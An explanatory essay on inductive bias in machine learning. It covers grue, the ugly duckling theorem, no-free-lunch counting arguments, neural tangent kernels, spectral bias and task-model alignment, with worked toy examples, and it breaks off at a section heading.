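# Inductive biases and the similarities that learned systems generalise along

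## What an inductive bias is

A machine learning program uses examples to work out answers for new cases. The examples almost never fully determine those answers. An inductive bias is whatever makes the program choose one answer over another when the examples allow both.

Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe a program that has to learn which toy blocks are stable on a table. Its only two examples are a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. These fit the rule that blue blocks are stable and red ones are not, but they also fit the rule that cubes are stable and spheres are not. The colour rule predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put, the shape rule predicts that it will roll off, and nothing in the two examples favours either rule. People know from years of handling balls and boxes that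 shape is what matters here.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the word "bias" its technical sense in 1980. Gordon and Desjardins quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...". A generalisation is a rule that covers new cases as well as old ones. Any rule on which the blue cube rolls away is inconsistent with the instances, but a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape can both be consistent, and the bias is whatever decides between them. It may be an assumption someone deliberately wrote down or an accident of the order in which the program tries rules, and the definition doesn't require it to be a good basis for choosing.

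A learner without any bias would have to keep every function that fits. Taken together, those functions make all future outcomes equally likely, as Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, point out. (The no-free-lunch theorem turns a related thought into a precise result about averages over all possible functions.)

### The basic vocabulary

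AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, has an example that introduces most of the other terms. Someone wants to predict how energetic they will feel. They log their energy occasionally for a couple of days, then connect the points with straight lines and extend the first and last lines beyond the period they logged.

The log entries are the training data. The true course of the person's energy is the target function, which pairs every input (a time) with its correct output (a level of energy). The learner has access to it only at the logged times. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner chooses from, in this case curves made of straight pieces. A loss is a number that grows as predictions get further from the recorded outputs. A common one is the mean squared error over the $N$ examples, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is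 the prediction and $y_i$ the recorded value. The joined-up line has a training loss of zero, and so do infinitely many other curves.

The line predicts energy reasonably well between log entries, which is interpolation, and it does better as the entries get denser. Predicting past the last entry is extrapolation, and there the line may keep falling forever while real energy goes up and down. More logging would not fix this, because a curve that ends in a straight line cannot follow a repeating pattern indefinitely.

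An input is in distribution if it resembles what the source of the training data produces, and out of distribution if it does not. In *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, Ting (2025) gives an out-of-distribution example from science, in which a model trained on simulations is applied to real observations. The boundary between the two is not sharp. The blue sphere has a size, a colour and a shape that all occurred in training, but never in that combination. Ting also notes that when inputs have very many dimensions, as images do, data points become isolated from one another, so even an ordinary new input may not be close to any training example. Inductive bias therefore affects predictions on in-distribution inputs too, but mistakes there are easier to catch because fresh test data from the same source will reveal them.

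A prior is a set of weights that hypotheses carry before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis $h$ by the probability that $h$ gave to the observed data $D$, and then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose the block learner starts with a weight of 0.2 on the colour rule, 0.8 on the shape rule and zero on every other rule. Both rules predicted both examples with certainty, so the multiplier is 1 for each and the weights don't change. The learner's probability that the blue sphere will stay put is therefore 0.2, the prior weight on the colour rule. One stable red cube would reduce that weight to zero. A prior is only one way to write down an inductive bias. A neural network, a function with many numerical weights that training adjusts step by step, usually has no explicit prior but still has an inductive bias.

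### Bias as a standard of similarity

A learner that predicts the blue sphere will stay put has applied the blue cube's label, "stable", to it, and so has treated the two as alike in the respect that matters. A learner that predicts it will roll off has treated it as like the red sphere. Saying that the first learner is biased towards colour rules describes the same fact, and gives the same predictions, as saying that it groups blocks by colour.

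A learner can be built from a measure of similarity. The nearest-neighbours method, which *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses to illustrate inductive bias, predicts the answer for a new item from the training items closest to it. All of its bias lies in how it measures closeness. The blue sphere's nearest neighbour is the red sphere if a difference in shape counts for more than a difference in colour, and the blue cube if colour counts for more. Kernels, functions that score how alike two inputs are for the purpose of prediction, play the same role but let training items influence a prediction to different degrees.

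One can also start from a learner and recover its similarity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, do this by fitting a model to many small synthetic datasets and recording which pairs of new inputs get matching predictions. They want to know whether the model's groupings match some proposed account of the states behind the data. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that the account assigns to input $x$, and $\hat{m}_D$ for the function the model learns from dataset $D$. For yes-or-no outputs they compute two scores:

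$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB is high when the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB is high when it gives different answers to inputs in different states. Both are necessary, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

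Their results show that a model can predict well without generalising along the expected similarity. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) to output the force on each planet. The forces it gave did not fit any sensible law of gravitation, and the law they implied changed with the slice of data. In models trained on the board game Othello, extrapolations followed the set of legal next moves rather than the full position on the board. A low loss on the training task is therefore weak evidence about which similarity a model will follow on a new task.

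### Other things that go by the name of bias

In statistics, bias is a kind of error. Dietterich and Kong define it by imagining that one draws many training sets of the same size, trains the learner on each and averages the resulting functions. Statistical bias at an input $x$ is the gap between that average and the target:

$$\text{Bias}(x) = \bar{f}(x) - f(x)$$

Straight lines fitted to a sine wave, for example, will miss systematically at every bump. Variance is the scatter of the individual functions around their average. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Lowering one often raises the other, which is called the bias-variance trade-off.

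The two senses are related, but a learner can have a lot of inductive bias and little statistical bias. Dietterich and Kong ran several learners on an artificial problem with six classes and sloping boundaries between them. They count a test point as a systematic error if more than half of the trained functions misclassify it. The table includes C4.5, which builds decision trees that classify an input by testing one feature at a time.

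| Learner | Mean errors | Systematic errors (bias) | Remainder (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5 with at least 25 training examples in each leaf | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |

Every learner in the table has an inductive bias, since each makes predictions for points outside its training data. The bias of nearest neighbour suits sloping boundaries, so it makes few systematic errors, but its variance is large because a small shift in one example can move a boundary. Forcing C4.5 to build small trees makes its predictions vary less, but mostly makes them less accurate.

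Social bias is unequal treatment of people from different groups. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines this and the other senses of bias as violations of a symmetry that is relevant in the context. On their account, inductive bias is unequal treatment of data points or theories, and any inference beyond the data requires it. A particular inductive bias can still be a bad one. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from $y = x^2$, where the model stays inaccurate however much data it gets. An inductive bias can also produce a social bias, as when a hiring model extends the label "good candidate" along a property that correlates with sex.

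Engineers deliberately set part of the inductive bias through regularisation. They add a penalty to the loss, for instance on large weights, to steer training away from functions they distrust. The penalty is never the whole bias, because a network trained without one still ends up at one function out of the many that fit. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the choice of hypothesis class is also a choice of bias. The standard guarantee is only that the function with the lowest training loss will come close to the best in the class, and even the best may be poor.

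### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias excludes some functions, so a learner restricted to straight lines cannot return a parabola whatever the data. A soft bias ranks functions, and enough data can still lead the learner to choose a disfavoured one. In terms of priors, a hard bias gives the excluded functions zero weight, which no evidence can raise, while a soft bias gives functions unequal weights above zero. Dietterich and Kong call the two kinds absolute and relative, and *Technical Note*, a paper on the stability of learners, uses the terms exclusive and preferential. It also describes how to measure a soft bias by how much more accurate the disfavoured function has to be before the learner picks it.

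With hard biases alone there is an awkward choice to make. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes it as finding a hypothesis space large enough to contain a solution and small enough to generalise reliably from a reasonable amount of data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that one can avoid the choice by keeping the space large and ranking what is in it. His running example is a polynomial of high degree, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, with the loss

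$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The left-hand term measures misfit to the data. The sum is a penalty that increases with each higher power of $x$. If the data lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty favours the straight line. This is a simple example of simplicity bias, a preference for less complex functions among those that fit. If the data curve, the fit uses higher powers as needed. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalised one of degree 15, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case.

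The same approach works on real architectures. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, has a hard constraint: it applies one small filter at every position, so shifting the input shifts the response. Wilson also reports work on softer constraints, which leave the network free to break the symmetry but biased towards keeping it. These networks often matched perfectly constrained ones where the symmetry held exactly, and did much better where it held only roughly or not at all.

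Wilson concludes that restrictions on the hypothesis space are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealised universal predictor, holds that every learning method, including deep networks, must have restrictive inductive assumptions. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what "restrictive" means. With ten data points, a steep enough penalty on high powers determines the outcome about as firmly as a ban would. Unlike a ban, the penalty matters less as data accumulate.

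There has been a similar argument about language models. Rawski and Heinz objected that any learner has at least one hard constraint, a fixed class of computable hypotheses. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that in large neural networks, the limits of that class determine the bias less than the soft constraints within it. That seems right, because large image networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, so their hypothesis class excludes too little to explain why they do well on real labels.

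### Where a bias comes from

In a modern model there are at least six places where a bias can enter.

- Architecture: the wiring of a network makes some functions easy to express and others awkward or impossible, as the shared filter of a convolutional network does.
- Initialisation: the starting weights affect which functions training can readily reach, a point that *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) puts by describing learning as movement through a space of states.
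- Optimiser: when many settings of the weights have equally low loss, the procedure that adjusts them still comes to rest at one.
- Data: the choice of examples decides which properties vary together and which come apart, and engineers can add altered copies, such as mirrored photographs, to make a difference count for nothing.
- Pretraining: a first round of training on a large general dataset leaves behind groupings along which the model extends whatever it learns later.
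- Prompt: the text a user gives a language model can include an instruction, such as to go by shape, that changes how the model extends the examples beside it.

Whether something on this list counts as bias or as data depends on what one includes in the learner. Training text is data for a network that starts from random weights, but if someone later fine-tunes the trained model on fifty examples, the effects of that text are part of the bias that determines how the model generalises from them. Vafa and colleagues treat the already trained model as the learner, and they also count a language model that receives its dataset in the prompt as a learning algorithm.

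Every learner has a bias, but harder questions remain. Which similarities do trained networks and language models follow beyond their training data? How can we measure and change those similarities? Is there any reason to trust one of them other than that it has worked before?

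## Why data alone do not settle what counts as similar

One stable red cube would have been enough to rule out the colour rule for the toy blocks. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman, the physicist Satosi Watanabe and the computer scientist David Wolpert each produced an argument that counts against the idea that a learner with enough data could do without inductive bias. Goodman's argument is about the words people use to describe their evidence, Watanabe's is about counting properties, and Wolpert's is about counting functions.

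### Grue

In the 1950s, Goodman published what he called the new riddle of induction. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a chosen future time $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Bleen is the same with the colours swapped.

Every emerald anyone has examined is green, and because all those examinations took place before $t$, every examined emerald is also grue. The argument combines this observation with the principle that finding many As that are B, and none that are not, supports the claim that all As are B. If the principle holds for every word that could replace B, the same emeralds equally support the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two claims conflict over any emerald that miners dig up after $t$, which will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is. The second claim does not require any emerald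 to change colour, since an emerald that nobody examined before $t$ would have been blue all along.

Most people think grue is an artificial word because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green doesn't. Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with.

| | Examined before $t$ | Not examined before $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
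| Blue things | bleen | grue |

In the top row, a speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before $t$, or bleen and not examined before $t$, so for that speaker the definition of green mentions a date. Norton (2004) thinks the riddle adds little to older puzzles about induction, but stresses how general this answer is. The two pairs of definitions are identical except that the words are exchanged, so for any formal virtue of green, grue has a matching one. The other speaker also has a word for "same", and by that word grue emeralds stay the same colour after $t$, so we can't defend green by saying that green emeralds stay the same colour and grue ones don't.

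Norton objects that the symmetry holds only while one looks at nothing beyond the four words. Gems of the same type generally share physical properties, including colour, but not grue-like properties. An account of induction that can use this fact will favour green. A defender of Goodman can try to translate the facts about gems into grue-like terms, and then the rest of science, until no untranslated fact is left to appeal to. Norton replies that this defeats the purpose, because two complete descriptions of the world that match sentence for sentence are very probably the same description in two notations. He compares the case to a night in which every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. Leaving gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change. The frequency of light from an emerald would drop from 550 terahertz (green) to 275 terahertz (infrared), but every instrument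 would change along with it, so "green until tonight and infrared afterwards" would be another way of saying "green".

Norton seems right about the fully translated science, but this doesn't rescue the hopeful view. What favours green on his account is a fact about gems in general, which is not among the observations of emeralds, and he accepts that asking how anyone knows it leads to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He also describes a Bayesian answer, which gives "all emeralds are grue" a very low prior. Each green emerald may raise the probability of both hypotheses, but grue stays far behind because it started there. That low prior is itself an inductive bias. (Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, having featured in more past predictions, which is an appeal to track record.)

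### Similar in what respect?

We can't justify predicting that the next emerald will be green just by saying that a green one would be more similar to those already in the drawer. Goodman rejected this argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) because the future will be like the past in some way whatever happens. Suppose the measurements so far lie on a straight line. A next point on the line would be like the earlier ones because it falls on that line, but a point above or below it would also be like them, because some curve passes through all of them. A forecaster needs to know which of these similarities to follow.

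Goodman argues that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled". Saying that two stones are similar in being green fills the blank, but it means only that both are green, so the word "similar" adds nothing. Judging whether some things are more alike than others also requires weighting their properties, and the weights vary with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot is more concerned with weight and the passenger with destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red. The colourless pair look more alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye, so a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

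Some similarities may be steadier than this. Musical tones, for example, might be more alike the closer they are in frequency, though Goodman asks whether middle C is really more like the D next to it than like the C an octave up. He grants that if many laboratory methods agree on a map of tones or hues, the map is a good standard of similarity for conditions like those in the laboratory. But reliable maps of hues and of shapes still don't fix how much a difference in hue should count against a difference in shape, which was the question about the blue sphere.

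The philosopher W. V. Quine was more interested in where the weights come from. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he connects the grue puzzle to an "innate flair" for natural kinds, which are roughly the groupings that laws of nature apply to. As Norton reports his solution, induction should keep to terms like green because green is a natural kind term in our wider science and grue is not. In a passage that the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine describes the sense of similarity as an animal endowment. He thinks it is presumably a product of natural selection so far as it fits the regularities of nature, and that standards from scientific theory later take over from it. This plausibly explains how people came to have a useful bias. It also puts the source of that bias outside the observations at hand, because on Quine's account a child has some sense of which stones are alike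 before seeing any emeralds.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting every shared property does not avoid the need to choose a respect, because Watanabe proved that an unrestricted count is the same for every pair of things. He named this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, since by this count a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises. He uses "predicate" to mean a sentence with a name taken out, such as "is white".

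1. Any two things that differ at all have the same number of possible predicates in common.
2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has that the other lacks.

It follows that any two different things resemble each other to the same degree.

The theorem is the premise about predicates. Its simplest version, which Goodman also gives, treats a property as the class of things that have it. Take two swans, $A$ and $B$, and a duckling $D$. There are $2^3 = 8$ classes:

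$$\{\},\ \{A\},\ \{B\},\ \{D\},\ \{A,B\},\ \{A,D\},\ \{B,D\},\ \{A,B,D\}$$

The swans belong together to two of them, $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,B,D\}$. Swan $A$ and the duckling also belong together to two, $\{A,D\}$ and $\{A,B,D\}$. With a fourth bird there are 16 classes, and every pair belongs together to four. In general, a class that contains two particular birds may include or leave out each of the other $n-2$, so there are $2^{n-2}$ such classes. Another $2^{n-2}$ contain only one particular member of the pair, and $2^{n-2}$ contain only the other. Shared properties as a proportion of all the properties that either bird has are therefore

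$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

for every pair. Blumson's version with predicates comes out the same way. Six basic predicates describe how a die can land, and joining them with "or" in every combination gives $2^6 = 64$ predicates in all. A roll of one and a roll of three both satisfy "lands on an odd number", while a roll of one and a roll of two both satisfy "lands below three". Each pair has 16 predicates in common.

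The obvious objection is that not every predicate is a property. Being either swan $A$ or the duckling, for example, is hardly a way for two birds to be alike. Blumson replies that several principled ways of restricting the properties don't help. If one keeps only those that something actually has, the proportion is still one third. If one keeps only the most specific predicates, no two different things share any, so every resemblance drops to zero. He argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's middle position, which allows "and" but not "or" or "not", also reduces every resemblance to zero. Counting only the properties in fundamental physics doesn't help either, since swans don't usually resemble each other in the charge and spin of particles. Blumson doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible list. His own solution is to weight each property by how natural or important it is, instead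 of only counting properties.

Weighting the properties makes some pairs more similar than others again. Suppose the class $\{A,B\}$, which we call "swan", has a weight of 8, and every other class has a weight of 1. The swans then share properties with a total weight of 9, out of 13 for all the properties that either has, so their similarity is about 0.69. Swan $A$ and the duckling share a weight of only 2 out of 13, or about 0.15. But if swan $A$ and the duckling are the only birds on the left bank of the pond, and "on the left bank" gets the weight of 8 instead, the two figures swap. The birds themselves have not changed, so anyone who prefers the first set of weights is relying on a view about which properties matter.

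A short, hand-picked list of features has the same effect, because it amounts to giving every property off the list a weight of zero. The weights also define a kernel. If $w_P$ is the weight of property $P$, the kernel adds up the weights of the properties that two items share:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{P\,:\,x \in P \text{ and } x' \in P} w_P$$

With all weights equal to 1, this score is $2^{n-2}$ for every pair of different items. A learner that predicts by adding up its training items' votes, each multiplied by its kernel score, would then give every new item the same prediction. The ugly duckling theorem therefore describes a learner with no bias about properties.

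### Counting the functions that fit

If the labels in the training set follow species and ignore the riverbank, a learner can raise the weight of "swan" to fit them, but applying the new weights to other birds is itself a generalisation. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that, averaged over all possible target functions, any two learners make the same expected number of mistakes on inputs outside their training data, however they set their weights.

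Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Each of the other $n-m$ inputs could still have any of the $k$ outputs, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions have that output, whichever output it is. Whatever the learner predicts for that input is therefore right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit.

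In their example the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion. For each of the 19 possible answers at 0, $19^{15}$ of them give that answer, about 15 quintillion. Nearly everyone would guess the identity function, $f_1(x) = x$, which sends 0 to 0. But here is another function that fits:

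$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

"Mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ agrees with the identity on all the data. At 0 the product is $-352$, which is 9 more than $-361$, a multiple of 19, so the function gives 9.

The size of a hypothesis class does not by itself make $f_1$ a safer guess than $f_2$. There are only $19^2 = 361$ functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$, against $19^4 = 130{,}321$ cubics, and a smaller class carries less risk of fitting the data by luck. But Ebtekar and his co-authors show that $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361 functions. It multiplies out to $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, so it is in the class of all functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. They built this class after seeing the data, but someone could have written it down beforehand, and the guarantee about small classes would have applied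 to it equally. That guarantee does not specify which small class contains a good approximation to the target. Preferring low powers of $x$ isn't a general solution either, because it does badly on some functions that seem simple, such as rounding down to the nearest ten.

The counting argument still holds when the learner tests on fresh data. Suppose the learner picks at random from the functions that fit, checks each pick against the true value at a further input, say 15, and keeps drawing until one passes. The functions that pass are still spread evenly over all 19 answers at 0. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing between two learners by seeing which does better on held-out data. Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all targets, always choosing the one that does worse would do equally well.

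### One symmetry behind all three

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, presents a general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and the ugly duckling. The ugly duckling theorem is also the no-free-lunch count for a single training example. A class of birds is a function that assigns yes or no to each bird, so $k = 2$. If a learner has seen one bird labelled yes, then by the count in the previous section, the number of functions that fit this example and also assign yes to a second bird is $2^{n-1-1} = 2^{n-2}$, which is Watanabe's number.

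Grue and green, like $f_2$ and $f_1$, agree on everything examined and differ elsewhere. Either member of each pair can also be defined in terms of the other. If we take $f_2$ as basic, the identity becomes $f_2(x) - (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ and looks like the contrived one. In each argument, every candidate (a predicate, a class or a function) starts with equal standing, and the data rule out only those that disagree with them, so the remaining candidates still have equal standing.

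The best objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that weighting all functions equally is itself an assumption. If all functions on the 19 values are equally likely, the value at one input carries no information about the value at any other, so averaging over them uniformly means assuming a world without regularities. Of the $19^{19}$ functions in the example, only 361, or about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$, have the form $a_1x + a_0$, and almost all the rest look like random noise. Image networks that learn random labels do no better than chance on new images, because those labels have no regularities either. With real labels they do far better. One learner could therefore beat another on every problem people actually have without contradicting the theorem.

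Wolpert's reply was that the uniform average is only a device for counting. He also proved a version that averages over all weightings of the targets, in which any two learners do equally well. That doesn't seem to remove the difficulty, because giving equal weight to every weighting is also an assumption. A more modest point survives the objection, which is that the training data don't contain the assumption that real targets are mostly regular, and regular in a way that suits a particular learner. Ebtekar and his co-authors add that a record of past problems can't be the ultimate source of that assumption, since the same counting argument applies to a series of problems. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue that a learner can still be justified relative to assumptions its user brings to the task.

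## The similarity built into a network's training

A neural network usually has no explicit prior, but one can calculate from a single step of training which inputs it treats as alike.

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights $\theta$ a little at a time to lower the loss. Suppose the current example is $x'$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x')$ lists how much the output at $x'$ would change for a small change in each weight, and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

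$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The same weights also produce the output at every other input $x$, so that output changes too. For a small step the change is approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\ell'\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave $K$ its name. The value of $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are for a particular network. If it is large and positive, correcting the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$ in the same direction. If it is zero, the output at $x$ does not change, and if it is negative, the output at $x$ moves in the opposite direction.

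A very small model of the toy blocks predicts stability with $f = w_1c + 2w_2s$, where $c$ is colour (1 for blue, −1 for red) and $s$ is shape (1 for a cube, −1 for a sphere). The 2 is there because someone recorded shape on a scale twice as large. The model's kernel is $K = cc' + 4ss'$, which is 5 for the blue cube with itself and −3 for the blue cube with the blue sphere. Both weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step towards an output of 1 (stable) on the blue cube, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error. The output for the blue cube rises to 0.5 and the output for the blue sphere falls to −0.3, so the model now predicts that the blue sphere will roll off. If colour had been on the larger scale instead, the blue sphere's output would have risen to 0.3. A choice of units can therefore produce either bias without anyone intending it.

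### When the kernel is fixed and when training changes it

In the block model, $K$ does not depend on the weights, so it is the same at every step. If the outputs also start at zero, the trained model's prediction is a sum of votes from the training items, each multiplied by a kernel score, as it was for the learner in the ugly duckling discussion.

In a network with several layers, the gradients depend on the current weights, so $K$ can change as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change in $K$ vanishes as the number of units in each layer goes to infinity. In that limit, $K$ depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the spread of its starting weights. Each unit's activity changes less during training as the layers get wider, although the units together still change the output. The proof is for fully connected networks with a particular scaling of the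 weights. In experiments on points around a circle and on handwritten digits, wide networks behaved much like the limit. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that similar results exist for other architectures, and treats training with a fixed kernel as a reasonable approximation to training any sufficiently wide network.

With a fixed kernel, the training data determine what the network predicts but not which inputs it treats as similar. That part of the bias is set before training begins. In networks of ordinary width, training can also change the kernel, which is one way to describe feature learning.

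A second layer in the block model is enough to show this. Let $f = a_1w_1c + a_2w_2s$, with both properties on the same scale. The kernel is now

$$K = (a_1^2+w_1^2)\,cc' + (a_2^2+w_2^2)\,ss'$$

If all four weights start at 0.1, colour and shape each count for 0.02. Training on blocks of every colour and shape, with labels that follow shape alone, raises the product $a_2w_2$ to 1. Both $a_2$ and $w_2$ are then 1, so shape counts for 2, while colour still counts for about 0.02. If the model is then trained on a new label, a correction on one block will spread mostly to blocks of the same shape. In much the same way, pretraining can leave a network with a similarity that fine-tuning then uses. But if the training set had contained only the blue cube and the red sphere, colour and shape would have grown equally. Feature learning can't favour one of two properties that the data never separate,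 unless the starting weights or the architecture already favour it.

### Spectral bias

A fixed kernel also determines the order in which a network learns things. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs, $\phi_i$, that the kernel rescales without changing its shape:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. In the first block model, averaged over the four kinds of block, the eigenfunctions are shape, with eigenvalue 4, and colour, with eigenvalue 1. Any error the network makes on its training inputs splits into parts along the eigenfunctions. Jacot and colleagues showed that for squared error each part shrinks separately, at a speed set by its eigenvalue:

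$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,\exp(-\eta\,\lambda_i\,t)$$

Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and another is 0.01. When $\eta t$ reaches 5, the first error has fallen to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its starting size, while the second is still at $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. The second error doesn't fall below 1% until $\eta t$ is about 460. Stopping training early therefore gives a function made almost entirely of the first pattern, which can be useful if the slow patterns are mostly noise.

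In typical networks the large eigenvalues belong to smooth patterns that vary slowly across the inputs (low frequencies), and the small ones to patterns with many wiggles (high frequencies). This is called spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrated it by training networks on sums of waves. In one version all the waves had the same height, and in another the heights rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. The networks fitted the low frequencies first in both, even though the high frequencies made up most of the error in the second. This counts against the intuition in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) that low frequencies come first because they make up most of the error early in training, though that may be true of many physical datasets.

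The size of the effect depends on the network's design. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that in shallow, very wide networks the learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. It also found that two-layer networks without constant offsets (bias terms) cannot represent odd frequencies, even some fairly low ones, and that adding the offsets fixes this. "Low frequency" also only has meaning relative to a chosen set of patterns. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias relative to the eigenfunctions of a chosen operator, and notes that experiments have found it both for ordinary waves and for the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel.

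In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) also found the effect in modern image classifiers. However, the changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier apparently needs to be smooth within a class and able to change quickly elsewhere, so a general preference for smoothness explains only part of its success.

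### Which targets need few examples

The exponential formula describes training time. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a matching result for the number of examples. They used methods from statistical physics to calculate the typical error of a learner with a fixed kernel on new inputs from the same source. After $P$ examples, its average prediction contains this fraction of the target's component along eigenfunction $i$:

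$$\frac{P\lambda_i}{P\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the kernel, the regularisation and $P$. Once $\kappa/P$ has fallen to 0.01, the learner has on average learned 99% of a component with eigenvalue 1 and 50% of one with eigenvalue 0.01.

A target is therefore easy for a kernel if most of it lies along the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment and measure it by a running total. If $p_i$ is the squared size of the target's component along eigenfunction $i$, with the largest eigenvalue first, then

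$$C(\rho) = \frac{\sum_{i\le\rho} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

is the share of the target in the top $\rho$ eigenfunctions. For two noise-free targets on the same inputs, if $C$ is higher for one of them all the way along, that target has the lower relative error at every sample size. In the first block model, a label that follows shape has $C(1) = 1$ and a label that follows colour has $C(1) = 0$.

They tested the account on handwritten digits, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in both cases, but $C$ rose faster for 0s and 1s. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones.

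Adding examples can increase the error for a while if the labels are noisy or if part of the target lies along patterns with an eigenvalue of zero. The kernel can't express those patterns, so that part of the target acts as noise when the kernel learns the rest. In the experiments with noisy labels, the rise came entirely from variance, and the theory shows that stronger regularisation can reduce it.

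Task-model alignment explains why a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because for any kernel with unequal eigenvalues there are targets that lie mostly along the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. Computing $C$ requires the target, or a large labelled sample of it, so the measure can explain a success but gives no reason to expect one on an unfamiliar task. Like the formula for the error, it applies only to new inputs from the training distribution.

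### How architecture favours some directions

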